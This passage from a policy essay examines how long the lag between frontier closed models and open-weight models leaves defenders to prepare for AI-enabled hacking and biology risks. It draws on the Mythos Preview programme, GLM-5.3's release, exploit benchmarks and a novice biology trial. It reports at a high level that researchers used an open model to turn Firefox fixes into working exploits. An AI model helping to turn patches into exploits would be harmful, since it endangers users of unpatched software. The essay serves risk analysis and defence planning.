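For Firefox, either four or seven months is long enough to make fixes and release them to users. Mozilla made 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic analysis of 18 Firefox security fixes, found a median of 19 days between a fix and its release. Together, the two steps take about seven weeks.

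Most organisations are slower. According to the same analysis, companies typically need many weeks or months to deal with a vulnerability in their systems. For example, a hospital group might need 12 weeks to test a fix and install it on every machine.

| Lag of open models | Total time | Time left to find and repair the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, the longest in AISI's 2025 tests | 43 weeks | 31 weeks |
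| 7 months | 30 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 4 months | 17 weeks | 5 weeks |

When the lag falls by 60 per cent, from ten months to four, the time left for finding and repairing the flaw falls by more than 80 per cent, because the hospital takes as long as ever to install the fix. For the same reason, small delays matter more when the lag is short. If a developer holds back its weights for an extra two weeks, the time for finding and repairing the flaw grows from five weeks to seven.

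Some defences would take longer than any of these periods. A hospital may have to wait years for the money to replace a scanner that no longer gets software updates. Vaccines that work against many pathogens would probably take longer still. This work has to begin before anyone knows which model will make it urgent, so F, the warning from forecasts, matters more for it than a few months' lag.

Fixing flaws also gives attackers information. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A longer buffer does not address this problem, because each new fix gives attackers another chance to build an attack before users update. Mozilla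 has shortened the delay by releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

### The Mythos buffer

Claude Mythos Preview is a test of the idea. Epoch AI judged it to be about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, so forecasters who relied on the trend would have had little warning. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected companies including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

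A paper on the programme compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had excluded. According to a post that the Romanian news agency Mediafax reproduces in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), each of the 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected, on a base of 29. The gain fell from about 120 per cent to about 40 per cent when the researchers compared the 13 with 26 large companies from outside China instead. The lower figure is probably fairer because these firms are more like the 13, but Anthropic chose the participants and may have picked those best able to use the model.

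The buffer ended in late summer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because of the model's hacking ability. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, it published them around August 28, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-protected software. The post in Mediafax gives Mythos Preview 57.2 on the same test. Z.ai ran its own test, so the gap between the models may be larger than these scores suggest.

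If the 13 companies kept up the same rate throughout those 143 days, they would have disclosed about 2,200 extra flaws at the higher estimate and about 700 at the lower one. This is a considerable achievement, but the benefit went mostly to the largest companies, and only one of the 13 was a bank. Smaller organisations benefited when they used repaired products such as Windows or Chrome, but they could not check their own software with the model.

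The effects of GLM-5.3's release are disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally defends them, noticed that little seemed to have changed a month later. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos itself in April. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread.

Then a wave of disclosures, which people called "Black October", revealed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He admitted that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. A criminal with a working attack on Firefox still has to get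 people to visit the website that carries it.

Nobody has shown how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the wave. A rise in disclosures may even be good news, because defenders disclose flaws to fix them, whereas a criminal would keep quiet. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, but he took this as a sign that the system was working. So far the evidence favours Toner's expectation that preparation reduces the damage over the view that one open release means catastrophe. However, two months is too short to rule out catastrophe, and nobody knows what October would have been like without the work that began in April.

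Developers have started to look for other ways to limit the harm. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the model. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. It still outperformed its predecessor, so the precaution slowed the spread of hacking skill only a little. China, where most of the leading open models come from, has also proposed export controls on AI that generates malicious software.

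American companies have continued to select their users. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to some customers in its restricted-access programme. But the resulting advantage may be small. Mediafax reports that in a test by the evaluation company Vals, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81 per cent of its objectives in simulated company networks, while an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder of two scenarios, where OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

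This is a workable compromise for Hoffman and Beato because the public can keep using nearly all of a frontier model's capabilities while the company withholds the model's best hacking skills for a few months. But the delay helps only if many defenders can use it to prepare, which is an argument for widening the selected group as fast as the company can check its members.

### Biology

Nobody has measured an equivalent lag for dangerous biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. Biological harm would also be harder to reverse than damage from hacking, because a company can restore a computer from a backup but nobody can recall a virus after its release.

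AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions about laboratory work, writing protocols and solving problems in the lab. CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, so people can get some of this help from a model with weaker safeguards.

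Knowledge alone may not be enough for a beginner to succeed at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. On the main measure, four people with AI help succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

The result suggests that the models of the time did not turn many novices into capable laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The difference has a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of the same advice.

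The age of the models tested also matters. Open models trail the leading closed models by roughly four to eight months in general ability, so models comparable to those of mid-2025 were probably available to download by early 2026. A careful trial can take up much of that lag, leaving less time to act on its results. No published trial of this kind has tested the models of 2026.

In 2025, without waiting for such a result, Toner cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The measures she proposed would take years. But disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment would also help in a natural epidemic, so governments would have reason to pay for them even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.
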